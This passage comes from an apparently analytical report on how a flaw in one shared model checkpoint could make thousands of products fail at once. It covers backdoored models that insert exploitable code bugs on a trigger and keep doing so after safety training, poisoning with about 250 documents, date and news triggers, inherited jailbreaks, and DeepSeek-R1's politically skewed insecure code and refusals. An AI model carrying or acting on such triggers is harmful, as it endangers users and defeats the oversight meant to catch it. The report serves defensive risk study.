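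Whether to count products by checkpoint or by model family depends on the flaw. If someone puts a backdoor in one checkpoint, it affects products built on that checkpoint or its descendants, but not products built on another size of the same model. The stray-character defect in DeepSeek's V3.1 looks similarly narrow, since DeepSeek fixed it in the next checkpoint. Products built on those two checkpoints belong to the same family, but only some of them had the defect.

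A flaw that comes from the training data could affect many more models, because a developer can reuse the same data for many sizes and versions. If CrowdStrike is right that political training is why the word "Tibet" affects DeepSeek-R1's code, other DeepSeek models may have a similar weakness. But each would have learned it in its own training run, so the wording that triggers it and the damage it does could differ between models. An estimate of how many products could fail together within hours is therefore safer if it counts only those running the same checkpoint and treats the total for the model family as a rough upper limit.

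### From downloads to running machines

Download counts are a poor stand-in for the number of products because downloads per product vary widely. A hosting firm can download a file once and use it to run a thousand customers' products, while a single server that fetches the file every morning adds 365 downloads a year even under the one-a-day rule. Longpre and colleagues call downloads "at best proxies" for use, and recommend using them to track broad trends and relative popularity over time.

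SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, counts machines rather than products. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to find computers running Ollama, a free program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. Over 293 days they found 175,108 of these hosts in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared repeatedly and accounted for roughly three-quarters of the observations, so these are the most likely to be in steady use.

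Although the hosts were scattered, many ran models from the same few families. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 were the three most common, in that order, whether SentinelLABS counted hosts, observations or days online. 40,694 hosts had both a Llama model and a Qwen2 model, so each of those families was on at least 23 per cent of all hosts. A single checkpoint's share must be smaller, because the hosts ran models of many sizes. The most common size band, 8 to 14 billion parameters, was on only 26 per cent of hosts, and that band includes several families.

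The hosts also stored their models in similar ways, with 48 per cent using a four-bit compression format called Q4_K_M. SentinelLABS warns that if models in a format like this mishandled certain sequences of text, a large share of the exposed hosts could be affected at the same time.

The warning is reasonable, but it describes a possible vulnerability that SentinelLABS doesn't claim to have found. It also concerns a shared file format rather than shared weights. Models in the same format share a rounding method and the software that reads the rounded weights, but the weights themselves can differ. A backdoor in a Llama file wouldn't affect the Qwen models, even if every copy of both was in Q4_K_M.

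More than 48 per cent of the hosts advertised that they could call tools. A host can support tool calls without its owner having connected anything dangerous to it, so 48 per cent would be too high an estimate of the share of products with the authority to do serious harm. About 5,000 hosts had these capabilities and were online 87 per cent of the time. They are probably the closest match in the scan to the coding agent in the running example.

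The biggest problem with the scan is that it covers only Ollama hosts exposed to the internet. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine unless the owner changes a setting, so SentinelLABS and Censys would have missed a bank with competent security staff. They would also have missed anyone who runs models on other software, such as vLLM, or rents an open-weight model from a hosting firm.

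The scan also includes machines that don't run a product. About 56 per cent of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, and many of these hosts are presumably hobbyists' computers. The average host had about four models installed by the end of the period, and an installed model may go unused for months. The total could therefore exceed the number of exposed products and still be far below the number of all products.

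### A working range

None of these sources gives the number of products running on a single checkpoint, so any figure would be an estimate. A rough range is still possible if its assumptions are stated.

Suppose that the most widely used text-generating checkpoint runs on 5 per cent of all installations. That lies between DeepSeek-R1's 2.8 per cent of recent downloads of every kind and its rough 14 per cent of the text downloads. For a low estimate, count only the 23,000 persistent hosts and ignore every private installation:

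$$23{,}000 \times 0.05 = 1{,}150$$

For a high one, suppose that private installations outnumber the exposed ones by ten to one, which is a guess:

$$175{,}108 \times 11 \times 0.05 \approx 96{,}000$$

A leading checkpoint plausibly has between 1,000 and 100,000 deployments, with 10,000 as a fair middle value. The low estimate is more reliable, though it counts each persistent host as one product. The high estimate could be much too high or much too low, because it depends almost entirely on a guess about private installations and a hosting firm's single installation may serve thousands of customers.

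If every size and version in a model family has the flaw and responds to the same trigger, the share is at least 23 per cent instead of 5, based on the hosts that had both Llama and Qwen2. The same calculation then gives about 5,000 to 450,000 deployments.

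## Do products built on the same weights fail on the same inputs?

A leading checkpoint may run in 10,000 products, but a flaw in the checkpoint matters only in the products that still have it. Inheritance means that a base model's flaw persists in a derivative or a deployment. The software company's coding agent runs the published weights unchanged, so it inherits every flaw. The clinic's fine-tuning or the bank's adapter could have removed a flaw, weakened it or left it unchanged.

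No one seems to have measured how much real products inherit flaws from the model they share. The existing work is from laboratories and covers ordinary mistakes, weaknesses that attackers can exploit, and deliberately planted behaviour. These need to be considered separately because a fine-tuned model could keep its parent's bad arithmetic but lose the parent's backdoor, or the other way round.

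### Ordinary mistakes

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave the idea an early test. They proposed that systems built from the same parts, such as training data or a base model, will tend to fail the same people. Their measure compares how often that happens with how often it would happen by chance:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{share expected if the systems failed independently}}$$

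If two systems each err on about 10 per cent of people and their errors are independent, both will err on about 1 per cent. If both actually err on about 3 per cent, $H$ is 3.

Bommasani and colleagues trained simple classifiers on loan and census records in two set-ups. All the classifiers were given the same records in the first, while each was given its own records from the same source in the second. As expected, $H$ was generally higher with the same records, although there were exceptions. Accuracy was almost identical in the two set-ups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in $H$.

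Sharing a model did not consistently make systems fail on the same inputs. In one experiment, systems had to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some were built on CLIP, a general image model, and others were trained from scratch on celebrity photographs alone. The researchers were surprised that the systems trained from scratch were the most likely to fail on the same people. They guess that these systems all learned the same quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training made the others less likely to do so.

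Among systems that shared a base model, those adapted by linear probing had more failures in common than those adapted by fine-tuning, in both images and text. Linear probing leaves the base model unchanged and trains only a small classifier on top of it, whereas fine-tuning can change every weight. The text experiments, which used the language model RoBERTa, also included a method that leaves 99.92 per cent of the weights unchanged. Its results were about the same as those of full fine-tuning, which suggests that the number of unchanged weights does not explain the difference.

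How much of the file a builder has altered may not show how many of the original model's mistakes the product inherits. The bank's adapter leaves every published weight unchanged, but it might still change the model's mistakes as much as the clinic's fine-tuning does. The evidence is old, though, and comes only from small models that sorted inputs into categories. The text collections had no people in common, so the researchers could compare failures on text only by gender.

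Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more recent models on a much larger scale. Using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, they took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
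|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so even models with nothing in common would agree more often than random guessers. Comparing different kinds of pairs is therefore more informative than comparing models with random guessing. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a typical pair from different companies and with different base architectures gave the same wrong answer to about 40 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 percentage points and sharing a company added 6.6. A pair that shared both would therefore agree about 54 per cent of the time, but most of that agreement would exist even if they shared neither.

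However, two models can share an architecture without sharing any weights. The pair in the study most like a base model and its derivative comes from Meta: a 90-billion-parameter model that handles images and a related 70-billion-parameter text model. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97 per cent of the time, far above the average of 60 per cent, though this is only one pair. Another pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87 per cent of their shared errors, so buying both would have given a customer almost no variety. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between those two models.

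Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked people independently, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview ($0.75^{20}$). With 20 firms using various language models, the figure was around 20 per cent. That is far higher than if the firms had ranked independently, but far lower than the 75 per cent expected if they had all used one model with one set of instructions and so picked the same people.

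Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found something similar among three hosted models with no known weights in common. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about world events, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Put into the formula for the effective number of independent products, this gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.77} \approx 1.2$$

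On this measure, three models are worth little more than one. But the correlation probably overstates how much the models share, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two models that answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception.

A fairer measure has to allow for agreement by chance. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82$ per cent of questions by chance. If the real figure is 91 per cent, the excess is 9 points out of a possible 18, so the adjusted score is 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this method in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and taking the models' confidence into account. They found that mistakes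 become more alike as models become more capable. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for shared companies and architectures.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and differences in the judged models' accuracy explained only part of the effect. A large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model's 67 per cent of the time. Yet the small Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model on multiple-choice versions with known answers, at 41 per cent to 51. The clinic would therefore learn less than it might expect by asking a related model to check its assistant's letters.

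### The same wrong circle

Engineers met this problem long before language models. They hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program independently and taking a vote among the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 versions written by students at two universities. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

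In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave five coding tools, running 23 models between them, the original specification for a program that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each combination of tool and model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases, and the researchers ran these on a million random inputs.

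Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the similarity because the expected number is higher for the whole group than for any one language. The Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, when fewer than three were expected.

Using a different programming language or a different tool did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the errors came from one part of the specification, which in effect requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always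 the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie nearly in a line, the circle through them is much larger than the smallest circle containing them, whose diameter is the distance between the outer two points.

Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. The number of joint failures within each language was also 419, which suggests that voting removed the individual mistakes and left the common one. Three copies of one model would presumably do worse as a voting group because they share more mistakes.

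The experiment used a single specification, and the programs came from many models, so it doesn't measure the effect of shared weights. But it is good evidence that systems that look quite different can have the same defect.

### Weaknesses under attack

Attackers look for inputs that make a model do something its developer tried to prevent. An input that works on a published model might also work on products whose builders have trained that model further.

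Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, developed attacks on several open-weight models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Against a fine-tuned version, attacks developed on its own base model consistently worked better than attacks developed on unrelated models. They assumed that the attacker knew which base model a product used but could not query the product itself. Such an attacker could prepare the attack on a private copy of the base model, where the product's operator would not see it.

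They could also tell from the base model's internal activity which attacks were likely to carry over, which suggests that the weakness was there before fine-tuning. They found a light defence that reduced the carry-over without spoiling the fine-tuned model's normal work. Inheritance of this kind therefore isn't inevitable, but a builder would have to know about the defence and apply it.

Carry-over from one model to another still leaves open how many different attacks it would take to break a whole group. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure for this. Systemic adversarial robustness, or SAR, is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool:

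$$\text{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M} \min \{\, |V| : \text{the attacks in } V \text{ together break at least } (1-\delta)M \text{ models} \,\}$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, $V$ is a set of attacks, $|V|$ is the number of attacks in it, and $\delta$ is the share of the pool that the attacker can leave unbroken. Suppose there are three pools of four models each, and the attacker wants to break all four models in a pool ($\delta = 0$).

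| What each attack can break | Attacks needed | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| One attack breaks all four models | 1 | 0.25 |
| One attack breaks three models, another breaks the fourth | 2 | 0.5 |
| Every attack breaks only one model | 4 | 1 |

Every model in the table can be broken, so a tester who examined them one at a time could get the same result for all three pools. To see the difference, the tester has to count how many attacks each pool requires. That number also depends on how many models must be broken. If three of the four are enough, the middle pool needs just one attack and its score drops to 0.25.

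Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Programs that differed only in their random starting numbers were easier to break as a group than programs with different designs and training. They then studied what happens when developers train different language models on the outputs of the same teacher model, known as distillation. One pool had six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and the other had eight models from five providers. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in each pool.

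| Stage | Pool of eight | Pool of six |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 5.41 | 3.26 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 4.07 | 3.07 |
| After further training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs | 3.82 | 1.73 |

This experiment tests the effect of shared teachers rather than shared weights. The eight models had different origins and did not become copies of one another, so the result shows that a whole pool can become easier to break even when its members don't descend from the same file. Products built on the same weights would share both an origin and a teacher if their builders also trained them on the same teacher's outputs.

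Part of the fall could come from weaker models instead of more similar ones, because further training can weaken a model's refusals in general, and a model that already complies with a plain harmful request counts as broken without any attack. In a separate pool of ten small models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the robustness of individual models fell by 5.3 per cent, while SAR, with a target of 85 per cent of the pool, fell by 15 per cent. The larger fall in SAR suggests that the models did become somewhat more similar. Comparing models that each learned from a different teacher would give a firmer answer.

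### Planted behaviour

In studies of planted behaviour, the survival rate depends on what is done to the weights. Compression does the least damage, and *Quantization Blindspots* reports a survival rate of more than nine in ten. Fine-tuning is harder to predict, and could plausibly leave almost all of the behaviour or almost none. It changes weights to reduce errors on the new examples, and a dormant backdoor causes no errors on examples that lack its trigger, so the training does not target it. Fine-tuning on the clinic's medical letters might still damage it by accident. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a preprint by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which a model that inserted exploitable bugs on a trigger went on doing so after safety training. A builder who knew the trigger, however, could train against it and might remove nearly all of the behaviour.

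Merging depends on where the flaw came from. Suppose two suppliers fine-tune the same base weights $w_0$, one making the changes $a$ and the other the changes $b$, and someone averages the results:

$$\frac{(w_0 + a) + (w_0 + b)}{2} = w_0 + \frac{a + b}{2}$$

Merging two suppliers' models by averaging their weights keeps the base weights $w_0$ intact but halves each supplier's changes. This doesn't dilute a flaw in $w_0$, and may even bring it back if one supplier's changes had suppressed it. A backdoor that one supplier introduced is less likely to survive, because only half of the change that created it remains. It might still work, though, since the effect of a change on the model's behaviour doesn't shrink in proportion to the change.

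A trait can also pass between models through training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student had the same starting model. The paper's explanation is that if two models begin from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on almost any text moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

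This makes derivatives of the same base model more closely connected than their lineage suggests. If the clinic's supplier generated practice letters with another derivative of the same base model, its assistant could pick up a trait from that derivative, and nobody reading the letters would notice. An assistant built on an unrelated model probably wouldn't pick up traits this way. This effect is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the results on shared teachers above, where most of the students had a different origin from their teachers.

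### Are the products too unlike to fail together?

A sceptic could doubt that products built on the same weights would fail at the same time, because the products differ in other ways. A clinic's assistant and a coding agent have different instructions, tools, data and users, and many builders also change the weights.

The sceptic is largely right about ordinary mistakes, because a shared error causes a simultaneous failure only if many products receive inputs that trigger it at about the same time. The programs in the Knight and Leveson experiments all received the same inputs, whereas the clinic's assistant never receives the coding agent's inputs.

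Products from separate companies can still make the same errors. Ghanem points out that the usual standards for independent checking require the checker to belong to a different organisation, which gives little assurance if both organisations fine-tune the same base model. Suppose the coding agent introduces a security hole in 10 per cent of its programs, and a reviewing tool from another supplier misses 20 per cent of such holes in general. If their failures were independent, 2 per cent of programs would get through with a hole. If the reviewer runs on the same weights and therefore misses 60 per cent of the holes this agent makes, the figure is 6 per cent. Ghanem calls the ratio of the second figure to the first, here 3, the coincident-failure ratio. He suggests measuring it for each pair of systems, and says that nobody has yet done so across building, defending and testing together.

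For planted behaviour, the objection groups together differences between products that have separate effects. Different tools limit the harm a product can do, and different instructions can keep the trigger from reaching it, but only a change to the weights affects whether it inherits the behaviour. A product with the SilentCall backdoor would probably stay harmless as long as its instructions never gave the date, but it would still have the backdoor and would be exposed again as soon as someone added the date.

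Some variety between products would also average out, leaving a smaller failure but still a mass one. For example, 6,000 products might have the flaw and meet the trigger, but each react with a probability of only 70 per cent because of differences in wording and chance. If these differences are independent, about 4,200 products would fail, give or take 35 or so. There would be only a handful of isolated incidents if the differences stopped nearly every product from reacting.

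The sceptic's best argument is that fine-tuning could prevent shared failures if it usually destroyed hidden behaviour, and the evidence doesn't rule this out. Tan and colleagues carried attacks over to fine-tuned models, which counts against the argument to some extent because it shows that hidden weaknesses can survive further training. But an exploitable weakness is different from a backdoor, and may be spread more widely through the weights than a backdoor is.

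### How many products still have the flaw?

An estimate has to separate the products whose builders trained the model further from the rest. Let $u$ be the share of products that run the published weights unchanged or merely compressed, and let $s$ be the share of the other products in which the flaw survives. If about 95 per cent of the unchanged and compressed copies have a working flaw, inheritance is

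$$I = 0.95\,u + s\,(1 - u)$$

Neither $u$ nor $s$ comes from a count of real products. Compressed copies are common in both the Granite family and the SentinelLABS scan. Setting both $u$ and $s$ to 0.5 gives an inheritance of about 0.7. The low estimate is 0.35, which assumes that only a fifth of products run the weights without further training and that the flaw survives in a fifth of the others. Setting $u$ to 0.8 and $s$ to 0.9 gives a high estimate of 0.94.

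So between a third and nearly all of the products built on a flawed checkpoint would plausibly still have the flaw. A reasonable middle value is 70%, or 7,000 of 10,000 products. This range applies to a flaw planted in the base model. An accidental flaw, such as DeepSeek-R1's reaction to the word "Tibet", might persist more or less often, depending on how closely the builders' own training overlaps with it.

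The middle value may also be a poor guide to any single case, because products don't inherit flaws independently. Most of the Granite family, for example, descends from two fine-tunes. If both had lost a flaw from the base model, their descendants would probably all be free of it, and if both had kept it, most of their descendants would probably have it too. The result for a particular flaw could therefore easily be near one end of the range.

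Researchers could narrow the range fairly cheaply by planting a harmless marker in a popular checkpoint, such as an odd phrase that appears only on a chosen cue. They could then put private copies through the fine-tuning and merging recipes that suppliers commonly use and count how many still respond to the cue.

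## What could set off a hidden flaw everywhere at once?

If 7,000 of the 10,000 products still have the flaw, they will fail together only if something triggers it in most of them at about the same time. Suppose instead that each product meets the trigger by chance about once a year, independently of the others. About 19 would fail each day, and in any six hours only about five:

$$7{,}000 \times \frac{6}{8{,}760} \approx 4.8$$

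For thousands to fail within hours, one signal has to reach them all, and the model in each has to react to it. Matsuoka counts rare phrases, dates and political or geographic settings among the possible triggers, and points out that whoever sends the signal need not be the person who planted the flaw. The kinds of trigger differ enormously in how many products they reach and how fast. (Copies of a misaligned model might also act together without any signal, which is a separate question.)

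### Dates

A date could set off a hidden flaw without anyone having to send it. A language model has no clock, so it gets the date from text, usually its system instructions, as the small SilentCall agents did.

A flaw triggered by a date would become active in every time zone within 26 hours, or everywhere at once if the servers run on universal time. Each product would then fail at its next request. A product that handles 1,000 requests a day would get one within a minute or two on average, while an assistant that people use only on Mondays might not get one for a week. It would still fail then, because the SilentCall backdoor stayed active after the chosen year began.

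Products that are never given the date are safe from this kind of trigger. A translation tool or the bank's help desk, for example, may have fixed instructions that don't include it. A backdoor that reacted to dates anywhere in the text would affect more products, but it could also go off early, for example on a document about next year's budget.

### News

A public event, such as an election result or the outbreak of a war, could set off a hidden flaw in many products at once, because it reaches them through users' questions, web searches and retrieved articles. Sara Price and colleagues studied this kind of trigger in a 2024 preprint, *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*.

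How many products would meet the event on the day depends heavily on how busy they are. If a fraction $p$ of requests mention it and a product handles $n$ requests a day, its chance of meeting the event that day is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If one request in 1,000 mentions the event, a product with 1,000 requests a day has a 63 per cent chance of receiving a mention that day, and a product with 50 has a 5 per cent chance. This formula assumes that the same share of requests mentions the event in every product, which is clearly wrong. A general assistant would probably receive a mention of an election result within minutes, but a coding agent could run through election night without receiving one. Mentions also become rarer as news ages, so a product that receives none in the first week may never receive one, whereas a trigger based on a date keeps its effect.

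Dates and future events have another advantage for an attacker, because a future date is missing from every product's traffic until the day it arrives and then appears in much of it. A trigger already common in every product's ordinary traffic would reach all of them, but testers would encounter it too, while one that nobody types is easy to hide but hard to deliver.

### Text planted where products will read it

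An attacker could put the trigger on a web page, in a mass email or in the documentation of a popular software package, and choose when to do it. The trigger would reach only products that read outside text, so it wouldn't reach the clinic's assistant unless the text got into a patient's records. An email arrives in minutes, but an agent reads it only when it next checks the inbox, and it could be weeks before many agents have read a given web page.

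The model must also react when it reads the text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on web text, 0.1 per cent of which they had poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to be an agent that types commands on a computer. They measured the share of test prompts on which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries.

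The share was 10.5 per cent for the largest model when the trigger was a rare string of characters inside a support ticket, chat message or log, and 92.7 per cent when it was a file path containing a particular company's name. Without a trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06 per cent of individual responses.

The 10.5 per cent success rate is rather weak evidence that planted text could set off thousands of products at once, because it allows 32 tries and the rate for a single reading must be lower. Hu and colleagues count 32 tries because a deployed agent meets a trigger over many turns and users. That makes more sense for an attacker who needs one success eventually than for one who needs thousands on the same day. However, the success rate rose with model size, from 2.1 to 4.0 to 10.5 per cent, and widely used models are often much larger than 4 billion parameters.

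The file-path trigger worked far better, but it targets one company. Other operators' machines would not normally contain such paths, and the company's own agents would encounter them whenever someone happened to mention a file there.

A flaw can be triggered at different times in different products and still do damage in all of them at once. The command in this experiment fetches and runs a script from the attacker's server, which the attacker can rewrite at any time. Agents triggered on different days could run a harmless script for months and then all receive a destructive version in the same hour. Hu and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only on machines that kept fetching the script. Defenders would also have only one address to block.

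### Gaperon, a published model with a planted trigger

Anyone can download a model with a planted trigger. In *Gaperon* (2025), Nathan Godey and colleagues describe their Gaperon models, which are trained on French and English and have 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They planted two harmless triggers during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Each trigger is three Latin words. One makes the model switch from English to French, and the other makes it switch to German.

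For each trigger, the training data had 25,600 poisoned samples among trillions of words and word fragments, and the model saw each sample once. In tests on 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked 91.2 per cent of the time in the smallest model, 98.9 per cent in the middle one and 99.3 per cent in the largest. Godey and colleagues released the models so that others could study how such triggers work and how to detect them.

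Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. It processes text in 32 successive layers and splits the trigger into nine tokens, or word fragments. To find out which parts mattered, they ran the model with the trigger obscured, copied in one part's activity from a run with the trigger intact, and measured how far the output moved back towards French.

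The model detects the trigger early, between the fourth and eighth layers. There, its attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position. No single head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect. The signal then crosses the middle layers in an unusual form, which simple classifiers that Kulumba and colleagues trained to tell French from English still label as English. It becomes French only at the last layer.

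*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined all three sizes of Gaperon and found that the trigger signal forms between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the network. It also compared the ten attention heads most involved in the trigger with the ten most involved in ordinary French or German. The two sets shared three to six heads, depending on the model and the language, when chance would give almost none. So the trigger seems to work largely through parts the model already uses to choose a language. The signal could still be hard to read in the middle layers, since it could join the ordinary path near the end.

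The risk of a mass failure also depends on how exactly the trigger must be reproduced. Kulumba and colleagues tested the three Latin words in the five other possible orders. Four still worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and complete reversal worked about 70 per cent. When they scrambled the nine tokens across the words, only 12 per cent of prompts still favoured French. A trigger like this could probably survive light editing, but not software that summarises a document before the model reads it.

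Gaperon shows that a published model can contain a reliable trigger. But users don't type the trigger phrase by accident, so copies of the model won't all switch to French at once unless somebody sends the phrase to all of them. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers would use a model's existing parts in the same way.

### Software updates

Thousands of products run on the same few programs for serving models and building agents. An update to one of these programs could add the date to every product's instructions, rename a tool or change how it compresses the weights, and any of these changes could trigger the flaw. But when builders compress the weights themselves, a flaw triggered by compression would appear in their products on different days.

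An update carrying the signal could take weeks to spread because operators install updates on their own schedules, and it would never reach an operator who stays on an old version. But a hosting firm can update all its customers' products in an afternoon, which makes it the most likely place for a simultaneous failure. Researchers would have to track a real update across many products to measure how fast it spreads, which was not part of Pallakonda's or Hu's experiments.

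An attacker who controlled a software update could put malicious code in it and wouldn't need a flaw in the weights. This route therefore matters more for accidental flaws, where an innocent change to the software triggers a weakness that nobody knew about.

### Messages between agents

Agents that read and write messages could pass a trigger to one another. Matsuoka distinguishes this from broadcasting a trigger to everyone, and notes that a broadcast that reaches the agents can cause a mass failure without any spread between them.

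The message keeps spreading if each carrier passes it to more than one new agent on average. Suppose an email assistant passes it to 0.6 other email assistants and 0.5 coding agents on average, while a coding agent passes it to 0.6 other coding agents and 0.5 email assistants. The message would die out among email assistants alone or coding agents alone, but when the two groups are connected, each carrier passes it to 1.1 new agents, so it spreads. In a similar example with made-up inputs, Matsuoka gets a combined figure of 1.092. Isolating agents from outside messages and limiting what they store lowers it to 0.381.

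A figure just above one wouldn't cause a mass failure, though. In a standard epidemic model, where agents mix at random and each passes the message on during only one round, the share $z$ that it eventually reaches satisfies

$$z = 1 - e^{-Rz}$$

where $R$ is the number of new carriers per carrier at the start. With $R = 1.092$ the message reaches only about 16 per cent of the agents, and it needs more than 50 rounds to do so among 7,000. With $R = 2$ it reaches about 80 per cent in perhaps 15 rounds. If agents check their messages every hour, that is less than a day.

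Random mixing fits the running example poorly because the products of the clinic, the bank and the software company have no reason to exchange messages. Spread between agents is more plausible inside one company that runs hundreds of them. Matsuoka cites laboratory work in which malicious text spread between agents, but warns against treating a controlled worm as evidence of uncontrolled spread on the public internet.

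### Topics and places

In a real case of a flaw that depends on the subject, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote significantly less secure code when a task mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. CrowdStrike put each of 50 programming tasks in 121 settings, which named a kind of customer, a place or group, both, or neither. It ran every combination five times, for 250 programs per setting and 30,250 per model.

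The rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent for an industrial control system in Tibet could be due to chance. At the higher rate, 68 of 250 programs were insecure, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. If the baseline also rests on 250 programs, the gap is only about twice its standard error, and a few gaps that large would appear by chance among 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike's post doesn't mention any correction for the number of comparisons.

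Still, chance probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because it was strongest for subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and a smaller model trained on R1's answers was often even more biased. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked for a web app aimed at Uyghurs and found severe security flaws every time, including one version in which anyone could open the administrator's pages. A similar request for a football fan club's site produced milder flaws.

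CrowdStrike suspects that the insecure code is an accidental side effect of political training, which it calls emergent misalignment. The technology news site VentureBeat describes the finding as censorship built into the weights and accuses DeepSeek of "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese regulation. The published rates can't settle whether anyone intended the insecure code. A separate rate for the Islamic State, one of the 121 settings, could test CrowdStrike's guess, because a model that writes worse code for any group it associates with something bad should also do so for the Islamic State. CrowdStrike's post doesn't give that rate or include a reply from DeepSeek.

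None of this would make products fail at the same moment. CrowdStrike put the words in the system instructions, which stay in place, so a product built for a customer in Tibet would write worse code from its first day. A trigger tied to a language could affect nearly every product in a country, but each would start to fail as soon as it launched. For products to start failing together, a topic would have to be rare until some date and then enter most conversations, as with the public event described earlier.

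### Triggers that spread the failures out

Some triggers depend on what one person or builder does. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that react to one person's natural voice in speech models. The backdoored medium-sized version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, produced the attacker's text for 90.2 per cent of the target's recordings and 1.7 per cent of other people's. Further training on clean data removed the backdoor, so some products built on such a model would lose it.

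If the target is an ordinary customer, the flaw appears in the few products that person speaks to, when they use them. Krčo and colleagues suggest that attackers might choose a politician or a chief executive. Many products might then transcribe the same televised speech on the same evening, which could set off the flaw in all of them at about the same time.

Krčo and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. The clinic's supplier would trigger such a flaw when it fine-tuned the model, and another supplier might do so four months later. The flaw would never be triggered in the software company's coding agent, because nobody fine-tuned it. Thousands of builders work on different schedules, so early failures could warn the others.

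### How much text it takes to plant a trigger

People other than the developer could also choose a trigger, because models learn from web pages that anyone can write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data to make the model write gibberish after a certain trigger.

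The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. In these experiments, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text. People had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

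Gibberish, however, is a simple behaviour that a user would notice immediately. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that further pre-training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that the harder part for attackers is getting their documents into the training data.

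*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts a number on that difficulty. It estimates that a poisoned comment on a web page has a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up in a training set, after the page has been collected and filtered. Getting 250 documents in would take about

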